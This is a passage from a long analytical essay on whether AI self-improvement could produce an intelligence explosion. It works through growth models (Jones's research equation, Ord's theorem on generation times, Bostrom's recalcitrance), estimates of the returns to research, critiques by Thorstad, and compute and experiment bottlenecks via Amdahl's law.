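At *p* = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 0.65 years, and each later doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before. These times (0.65 + 0.56 + 0.49 and so on) add up to 5, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. At *p* = 0.8, the first doubling takes 0.74 years, and each later one takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.

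The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that an exponent of 1 + 1/*n* gives *A* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, which is infinite at year *n*. The last column of the table shows the case *n* = 5. Any exponent above 1 makes *A* infinite in a finite time. An exponent of 2 does so after one year, and an exponent of 1.01 after a hundred years.

When the exponent is below 1, progress continues and only the percentage growth rate falls, though people often describe this as "fizzling out". At *p* = 0.8, *A* passes 4 million after a hundred years. In Yudkowsky's fizzling pile and Chollet's stagnating AI, by contrast, the improvements add up to a finite total. Ord points out that a power of *A* can't produce such a ceiling by itself. The equation needs another term that starts small and eventually cancels the growth.

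### Jones's research equation

To find *p*, we need to know how research turns effort into progress. Most recent work starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity.

The exponent λ accounts for duplication of effort. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 1.68, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.

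The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team achieves half the percentage growth once technology has doubled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

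If the number of researchers is fixed, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth fades. Jones argued that modern economies have grown steadily because the number of researchers has kept rising. In the long run, technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy. With these values, a research workforce growing by 4 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 1.25 per cent a year.

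But better software can increase the number of automated researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth models of this family generally become explosive once people can accumulate labour by reinvesting output. AI makes this possible because a company can spend its profits on more computers to run it, whereas it can't use them to produce more adult humans.

In the purest version of the argument, AI does all the research and even the computers stay the same. Let *C* be the fixed amount of computing power, and let *A* be the efficiency of the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

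d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β)

and therefore *p* = 1 + λ − β. Doubling the efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

### The exponent and the return to research

Economists usually state this condition in terms of the *return to research*, *r* = λ/β. In a period of steady growth, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces *r* doublings of efficiency. If *r* is above 1, that doubling of effort yields more than enough efficiency to double the automated workforce again. If *r* is below 1, each round of progress yields less than the next round requires.

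When β is positive, *r* > 1 and *p* > 1 are the same condition, because both mean that λ is greater than β. *r* and *p* are equal when both are 1 but generally differ otherwise. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give *r* = 1.2 but *p* = 1.1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the condition in both forms but writes γ for *p*. More confusingly, Ord writes "r" for the exponent called *p* here.

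The exact relation is *p* − 1 = β(*r* − 1), so *r* alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. With *r* = 1.2, *k* = 1 and *A* = 1 at the start, *A* reaches infinity in the model after ten years if β is 0.5, but after two and a half years if β is 2.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. It works through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research, so *p* is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first takes four and a half months, then after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast, and what would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five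 weeks.

In the same model, efficiency becomes infinite only two months later. Chan and colleagues take this as the point where the model breaks down, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also warn that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion would require.

The example sets λ at 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This value is surprising because Jones's idea of duplication implies that λ is at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 reduces *p* to 0.99, and the acceleration disappears. But λ and β are hard to estimate separately, and a lower λ would probably go with a lower β. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, *p* is about 1.28. The example is therefore more useful for showing how the feedback works than for predicting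 a date.

A company's own choices could also change the exponent. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use the same λ and β to calculate what happens if the company diverts part of its automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety research. If it diverted a constant half, the model would still reach infinity, but would take 2.6 times as long. To turn singular growth into exponential growth, the diverted share would have to rise with capability, reaching 47 per cent at ten times the starting level and 85 per cent at a thousand times. Li and colleagues also construct an example in which the singularity disappears but the ability to oversee AI still keeps falling further behind.

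### Faster than exponential but never infinite

The equation with a power of *A* leaves nothing between exponential growth and growth to infinity. Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of equation. Suppose instead that

d*A*/d*t* = *A* · log *A*

The percentage growth rate is now log *A*, which rises without limit, so growth is faster than any exponential. If time is in years and the logarithm is natural, *A* squares itself about every eight months. Starting from 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. It eventually passes any given number, but it remains finite at every date.

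This again follows from the doubling times. Under this equation, the *n*th doubling takes roughly 1/*n* years. These times shrink towards zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite total. Growth is singular only if the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

For any equation of the form d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), with *f*(*A*) always positive, the time from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

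*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

The integral adds up the time that each small gain takes. Growth is singular exactly when the result is finite.

Moravec had found almost the same example in 2003, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that *A* log *A* was more plausible than a power above 1 because it avoids infinity. Ord suggests how it could arise. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log *A* because they learn a little from one another, then their combined progress is proportional to *A* log *A*. But Ord admits that duplication of effort or harder ideas could easily cancel this small advantage.

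Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that growth is singular. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly like *e* to the power of 0.05*t*², with *t* in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but the measure would still be finite at any given time.

### Rounds of improvement

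All the equations so far assume that an improvement helps with further research the moment it exists. Real improvements take time to design, train and put to use. Ord calls the time for one full round of improvement the *generation time*, which has a surprisingly large effect on the mathematics.

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate *A*² per year. It becomes infinite after exactly one year. Suppose instead that the improvements arrive only at the end of each year, when *A*² is added to *A*. After one year *A* is 2, and in the following years it is 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but *A* is still finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any rule for the size of the improvements, as long as the rounds have a fixed length.

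Singular growth is possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computing speed doubles every two years until AI takes over the research behind the doubling. The next doubling still takes two years, but then the AI doing the research runs twice as fast, so the following one takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite four years after AI takes over.

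Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used more complicated equations, in which the growth of the automated workforce also depended on how much people spent on computers. He calculated that the workforce would become infinite after about 4.5, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on the spending. He added that such infinities usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He instead predicted that the scientific community would grow at least 100-fold in about 11 years.

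*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes a model in which each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, that speed grows like 1/(1 − *t*) and becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

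Both the simplified Solomonoff model and Moravec's correspond to *p* = 2. In Jones's terms, λ = 1 and β = 0 give this value, meaning that no effort is wasted and ideas never get harder to find. Chipmaking has been very different, because Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going, as Ord notes.

### Ord's theorem

Ord's main theorem states exactly when a process that improves in rounds has singular growth. It requires two things:

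- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Ord calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wondered how anyone could complete infinitely many steps. If the total time is finite, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date. If the improvements also have no upper limit, capability passes every finite level before that date. Both requirements are necessary for this, no matter how easily one of them is met.

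Two of Ord's examples show how little the size of the improvements affects whether there is a singularity. In one, each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, which soon produces numbers too long to write down. The *n*th round takes 1/*n* years. The first million rounds take about 14 years, but the total time for all the rounds is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the other, the *n*th round adds just 1/*n* to *A* and takes 1/*n*^1.01 years. All the rounds together take about 100.6 years, and by then *A* is infinite.

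If machines get faster quickly enough from one generation to the next, infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time. Moravec noticed that this doesn't happen if the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, but it does if the *n*th is *n*² times as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the total is then about 3.3 years.

### A minimum generation time

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops are slow. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and a better way to train a model from scratch takes months to apply. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but if the model never changes, these improvements will probably run out soon. Chan and colleagues say the largest training runs can take three months or more. More efficient training could shorten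 them, and developers can keep improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

A literal singularity is impossible if every generation takes at least some minimum time, whether that minimum is a month or a second. This is true however large the improvements are.

But growth can still be extremely fast without a singularity, so ruling one out is not very reassuring. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, it has increased only 64-fold. A year later it has increased about 260,000-fold, and after another year about a billionfold.

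Each round could also bring a larger improvement than the last. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that research depends on the AI systems that existed a few months earlier. They proved that any such delay, however short, rules out singular growth in this model. With a delay of three months and the values of λ and β above, the logarithm of efficiency would still double about every 6.4 months in the long run. In that time, a hundredfold increase would become a ten-thousandfold increase, and after another 6.4 months it would be a hundred-millionfold. They assumed in the proof that no improvement adds to the workforce until the delay has passed.

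Ord finds it plausible that each round would instead multiply capability by a roughly constant factor. In his scenario, progress might be exponential at first, while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Progress would finally level off as AI approached some limit of its hardware, algorithms or training data, which could be far below the best possible intelligence.

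Ord's theorem therefore refutes the most extreme form of the runaway argument unless generation times can shrink towards zero. It doesn't show that growth will be slow or stop near the human level. Ord adds that progress could be dangerous without accelerating at all. If AI research ran at a steady ten times its earlier speed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Recognising an explosion from inside it

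In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with *p* = 2 to estimates of the world's population over two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has been slowing in percentage terms since the late 1960s, and the total is only a little over eight billion. The curve had fitted the past rather well, but it failed because the relation between population size and growth changed.

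The same could happen with AI. Cunningham and colleagues define the exponent as the percentage by which progress speeds up, at a given moment, when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and they don't assume that it stays constant. It could be above 1 this year and below 1 later, if some other input becomes scarce. An acceleration that sustains itself now might therefore fade. Ord concludes more generally that unless you already know the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth.

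Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random and become more frequent as capability rises. Randomness doesn't change the condition *r* > 1, but it makes the date uncertain. In their example, if each improvement raises efficiency by 1 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that modelled capability reaches infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

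They also calculated how soon an observer could distinguish this from ordinary exponential growth, with a 5 per cent chance of error. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1 per cent, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes about six and a half months and leaves about ten months before infinity. If each improvement doubles efficiency, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two on average. Real observers know much less than this one, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the original rate of discovery and how much each improvement would raise that rate in an explosion.

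### Growing efficiency and growing intelligence

Many of these models describe growth in efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. In the version of Jones's equation above, *A* is the efficiency of software, and when it rises a thousandfold, the same computers can run a thousand times as many automated researchers, none of which has to be cleverer than before. Ord says "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for the result.

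Economists have a good reason for this choice, because efficiency, unlike intelligence, has a ratio scale. Ord also thinks the efficiency models may give a lower bound, because automated researchers could work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful than making it more efficient. The best mixture of the two should therefore do at least as well as efficiency alone. But that bound assumes AI can already do all the research that people do.

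Chan and colleagues also consider what happens if *A* stands for more efficient training instead. The same computers can then train a more capable model, but they don't run more copies of it. To get the same equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a given gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". The assumption could overstate the value of greater capability, or it could understate it, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

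This is Tadepalli's main objection to the standard model. If only the total research labour matters, enough first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes *efficiency*, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

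In his model, AI progress with fixed computing power and a fixed number of people keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people still have to do hold up progress. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has less computing power for each. In the simplest case, where the automated workforce grows in proportion to *A*, the condition on efficiency is *r* > 1. The condition on capability is separate and depends on how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. An estimate of *r* from efficiency data could therefore be well above 1 even though the feedback loop as a whole was fading.

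## Whether ideas for better AI get harder to find

Whether self-improvement accelerates or fades depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. The philosophers who first defended the runaway argument at length had almost no data on this and relied on general reasons to expect the gains to continue.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers turned Good's three sentences into an explicit argument about three levels of machine intelligence. AI is human-level, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something like a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

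The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, and can therefore design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If every generation gains 10 per cent, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

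Chalmers expects the gains to grow, if anything. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability here, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem right. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold over dozens of generations, and he assumes this without showing it.

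### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, offers a more detailed defence. He divides the question into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the design effort put into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion requires a lot of effort during a long period of low recalcitrance.

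In Bostrom's main example, a system doubles in intelligence after 7.5 months and reaches infinity after 18. You can reproduce these figures by starting the system at *I* = 1 and adding two kinds of effort, a constant amount from people and an amount from the system that grows in proportion to *I*. The two are equal at the start, when people alone would double the system in 18 months. The last ingredient is that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so a system that is twice as intelligent is also half as hard to improve by one more unit. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption:

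| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | infinite | – |
| Stays constant | 3 | 19 |
| Rises as *I* | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts that three of them describe plausible improvements. Engineers could simplify a computer copy of a human brain so that it runs faster, train a system on far more text, or give it better hardware. But Thorstad says none of this implies that the improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence. Humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, for example, but they have increased our abilities only to a limited extent. Developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of text, which made the models much more capable but did not suddenly produce superintelligence.

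Bostrom's other two reasons are that a single clever insight might complete the first superintelligence, and that a system might improve quickly once it improves mainly through general reasoning. Thorstad replies that both are possible but merely restate what Bostrom is trying to prove.

### Thorstad's grounds for doubt

Thorstad also gives five reasons to doubt any such argument. The first is the burden of proof. He thinks a long period of explosive growth in intelligence is improbable before we look at the evidence, so a few suggestive considerations aren't enough to make it credible. This objection is more persuasive against the claim that a machine will become a thousand times as intelligent in months than against the claim that progress will be unusually fast for a few years.

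His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The fish near the surface are easy to fool and get caught first, leaving deeper, shrewder ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

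Thorstad allows that machines would find it easier than humans to master a growing body of knowledge, and that the difficulty of doing so is one reason human research has slowed. But he says the underlying problem is that the easier ideas get used up, which makes new ones harder to find for any researcher, human or machine. He adds that even mildly diminishing returns would become severe when compounded over many rounds of improvement.

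He is right about the pond, but the workforce compounds too. One example is the equation for a workforce of AI researchers on a fixed number of computers, with λ = 1 (no duplicated effort) and β = 0.2 (ideas get harder to find slowly). After twenty doublings of efficiency, ideas are 16 times harder to find, but the same computers can run about a million times as many researchers, so percentage growth still accelerates. If β is 1.2 instead, ideas are about 17 million times harder to find, and percentage growth falls to a sixteenth of what it was.

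Thorstad's third reason is that one bottleneck can limit overall improvement. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't change, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. His fourth is that growth eventually meets physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

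Thorstad's fifth reason is his claim that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. As the example of chess ratings shows, this gap depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. But Thorstad needs the claim for his reply to Bostrom's use of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

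### Eighteen times the research effort

The best-known evidence on the difficulty of finding ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its results in several industries. It measures effort as an approximate number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

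Chips were one of their main examples. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, but research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher contributed only an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Across the American economy, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed. EIG, an American think tank, points to a similar pattern among inventors, whose share of the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged.

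These results are good evidence that ideas get harder to find. They don't show that returns are too low for an explosion, because an explosion depends on how much progress the extra effort produced. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort. Over the same 43 years, transistor density doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. The return to research, *r*, was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an *r* of about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but *r* was roughly fifteen times as high for chips as for the whole economy.

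The chip figures also matter for Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance. He supposed that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software, while the effort behind it stays constant. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

Thorstad's correction about effort is sound, but it changes little. Twenty-one doublings make about two million, so by 2014 the industry was adding about two million times as many transistors per year to the same area, with 18 times the effort. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement. Thorstad finds that it rose because he counts the effort per doubling, but if the unit is a transistor, it fell more than 100,000-fold. Correcting for the added effort lowers the growth exponent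 in the AI's feedback loop from 2 to about 1.8, which still leads to infinity in the model.

His other correction matters much more. If intelligence goes up by one step each time the number of transistors doubles, then each step did require 18 times as much effort by the end. The same history can therefore support Bostrom or Thorstad, depending on how intelligence relates to transistors. Both need to know how much better a machine becomes at research when its hardware improves, and Moore's law doesn't measure that.

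### Estimates for AI software

Measurements of software bear more directly on whether ideas for better AI get harder to find. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho survey methods for estimating how research effort turns into progress and apply them to several fields. If research effort in a field doubles every twelve months and the efficiency of its software doubles every ten months, *r* is 1.2.

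Some of their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually good public records of its development. They estimated *r* for Stockfish at about 0.8, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Their central estimates for other kinds of software, including computer vision, were mostly above 1 but much less certain.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson relied partly on this work in Forethought's 2025 study of an explosion driven by software alone. They concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. For a later simulation, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who take the possibility of such an explosion seriously, used values of *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If those values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* is above 1 is only about 58 per cent.

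Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies for the claim that software progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback loops. This is compatible with an *r* above 1, which leads to acceleration only once better software also means more or better researchers.

The largest weakness of these estimates is that nobody is sure what counts as effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency, or one every nine months. If the number of researchers doubled every 18 months, *r* would be about 2. But researchers also used many more computers for experiments. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every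 seven months since 2022. If research effort grew at that rate, *r* would be only about 0.8. Whether ideas for better AI look easy or hard to find therefore depends on how much of the progress came from the added computing power.

Matching GPT-2 is also an old target. An algorithm that reaches it with less compute may save a larger or smaller fraction when developers train a much larger model, and it may not help with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. Counting researchers ignores differences in their talent. *r* may also fall as software approaches the best possible efficiency, so an accurate estimate for the past decade may not hold for the next.

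Ho and Whitfill, in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They think experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. History alone can't easily settle the matter, because the numbers of researchers and computers grew together and their effects are hard to separate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that an intelligence explosion would require not only that improvement outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but also that researchers' thinking be able to replace computing power in research.

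### The rising price of progress

In November 2026 Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examined the cost of AI progress in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*. Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found progress had accelerated but each unit had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which they think makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

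Some people view recent accelerations with the same suspicion. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, when METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, some sceptics observed that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster. A company that triples its research budget and doubles its rate of progress is paying more for each gain.

But a rising price can also come from the choice of unit. Suppose that spending triples every year and the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 15 points. Each point then costs about 8 per cent more than the previous one. METR's time horizon roughly doubles with every 5 points, so it grows about eightfold in the same year. The price of each extra hour of time horizon therefore falls by more than half, even though the spending and the models are the same.

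A higher price per ECI point still matters because if spending can't keep tripling, progress will slow unless something else makes research more productive. AI itself might do that, but we can't tell from the price of past progress how much future systems will help.

Cunningham and colleagues try to compare the two effects. In their model, a one-point rise in the ECI has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. If the gain is smaller, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs it. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a rough calculation and say that the gain has been increasing. Their estimate supports the verdict *not soon* better than *unlikely*, and even *not soon* could quickly become outdated if the gain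 keeps increasing.

### When labour grows with technology

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general reply to Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns. They accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that growth can still accelerate because companies can reinvest their output in more AI workers.

If AI improves only its own software, *r* still has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. If companies also spend their income on more computers, any *r* above zero is enough. Let *N* be the number of AI workers and *A* the output of each. If companies reinvest a fixed share of output in more workers, *N* grows at a percentage rate proportional to *A*. In the long run, research makes *A* proportional to *N*^*r*, so the growth rate of *N* is also proportional to *N*^*r* and rises as *N* does. If *r* is one third, the value for the American economy,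 each doubling of the workforce raises its growth rate by about 26 per cent.

Inputs that nobody can increase, such as land, raise the threshold again. If doubling the number of workers without new ideas multiplies output by only 2^0.9, *r* has to be above 0.1, which is still far below the threshold for software alone.

So Bloom and colleagues' findings are compatible with explosive growth, even in the economy-wide case where returns are low. But economy-wide explosive growth requires AI to replace people in nearly every kind of work, including building factories and power stations. It could also be much slower than an explosion in software, because a chip factory takes years to build, whereas a program can be copied in minutes. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted.

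### Twelve thousand years of growth

The economic record may contain an example of this feedback. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He found that growth had been faster than exponential over the whole period. The model's central projection reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman takes this to mean that such a system is unstable and that something has to change, not that output will become infinite.

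The usual explanation is that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. On this account, AI could restore the loop, because a company that becomes richer can buy more computers.

Economic growth has sped up greatly at least once, although ideas were presumably getting harder to find the whole time. Robin Hanson has estimated that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era, and it now doubles in a little over twenty. A farmer in 1500 could reasonably have called today's growth rate extraordinary, which bears on Thorstad's claim that explosive growth is improbable from the start.

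But the early figures are mostly guesswork, since nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the evidence for a continuous acceleration is weak. Hanson describes separate periods of exponential growth with a few rapid transitions between them. Those transitions would suggest that another is possible, but not that a steady process is leading to it. Von Foerster's population curve is another reason for caution, because it predicted an infinite population in November 2026.

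Even a perfect record of world output would be evidence about goods and services, not intelligence. It supports the claim that more workers can speed up progress even as problems get harder, but not the claim that each AI system can design a much more intelligent one.

### A more moderate explosion

Thorstad can fairly answer that he never treated diminishing returns as decisive. He says they may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what we know, and he acknowledges that some models of explosive growth, such as Roodman's, already include them. He offers his grounds for doubt to put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, and he doesn't claim that one is physically impossible. He is arguing against the idea of a machine that quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

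Later philosophical work has mostly defended a less extreme claim. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Their claim doesn't require infinite growth, a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person, or even an *r* above 1 for technology as a whole.

Their figures for the whole economy imply an *r* of only about 0.31. For technology to grow ten times as fast in the long run, the research workforce must also grow ten times as fast, for example by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. No country could raise and educate people that quickly. But if AI could do the research, 40 per cent a year would be modest compared with the recent growth in computing power, which has doubled every seven months and so more than tripled each year.

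In this moderate version, AI speeds up research because the number of AI researchers grows, largely through investment. Progress slows again when investment slows. The calculation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that is not an objection to this version, though a shortage of chips or electricity would be.

Thorstad welcomes arguments for danger that don't need a full intelligence explosion, but says they have more to prove. Slower growth gives rival projects time to compete and society time to react, so it is less obvious that one system could take control. It is also harder to explain how a system with less extreme abilities could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. These demands are fair when progress takes decades, but they have less force if a century of progress arrives in ten years, because governments and safety researchers would have only those ten years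 to react.

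## Limits set by computing power, experiments and human judgement

The fifth step of the runaway argument is that no other input holds self-improvement back. A *bottleneck* is an input that limits output however plentiful the other inputs become. AI research might have several, such as the computers that run experiments or the people who judge which experiments are worth running. If any of these is a bottleneck, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would bring only limited progress.

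### When a tenth of the work can't speed up

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. AI can do nine weeks of the work, but the remaining week is spent on something it can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes one week, however many AI researchers you add.

In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

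1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With *f* = 0.9 it gives these values:

| Speed-up of AI's part | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of the whole project | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |

Thorstad's point about algorithms that can get at most ten times faster rests on the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who think a thousand times faster would bring a fiftyfold gain, which would be right if waiting for computers made up about 2 per cent of the work. He and Thorstad could agree on the law and still disagree about how much of the work can't be sped up.

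That remainder can also shrink. If AI learns to do half of the last tenth, the limit rises from tenfold to twentyfold. Tadepalli models this shrinking human share but leaves out the computing power that experiments need. He acknowledges that a shortage of computing power could by itself hold up progress.

### Labour and computing power as inputs

Economists usually treat the problem less rigidly. Let *L* be the amount of research labour, from people and AI together, and let *E* be the computing power available for experiments. A common formula for the research effort they produce together is

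*F* = (γ · *E*^ρ + (1 − γ) · *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number γ is the weight of computing power. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per researcher.

With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to *F* = 2*EL*/(*E* + *L*). One unit of each input gives one unit of effort. Ten times as much labour raises effort to 1.82, and a hundred times as much to 1.98. Even unlimited labour would only double it, because the researchers would still share the same computers.

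The limit depends very heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
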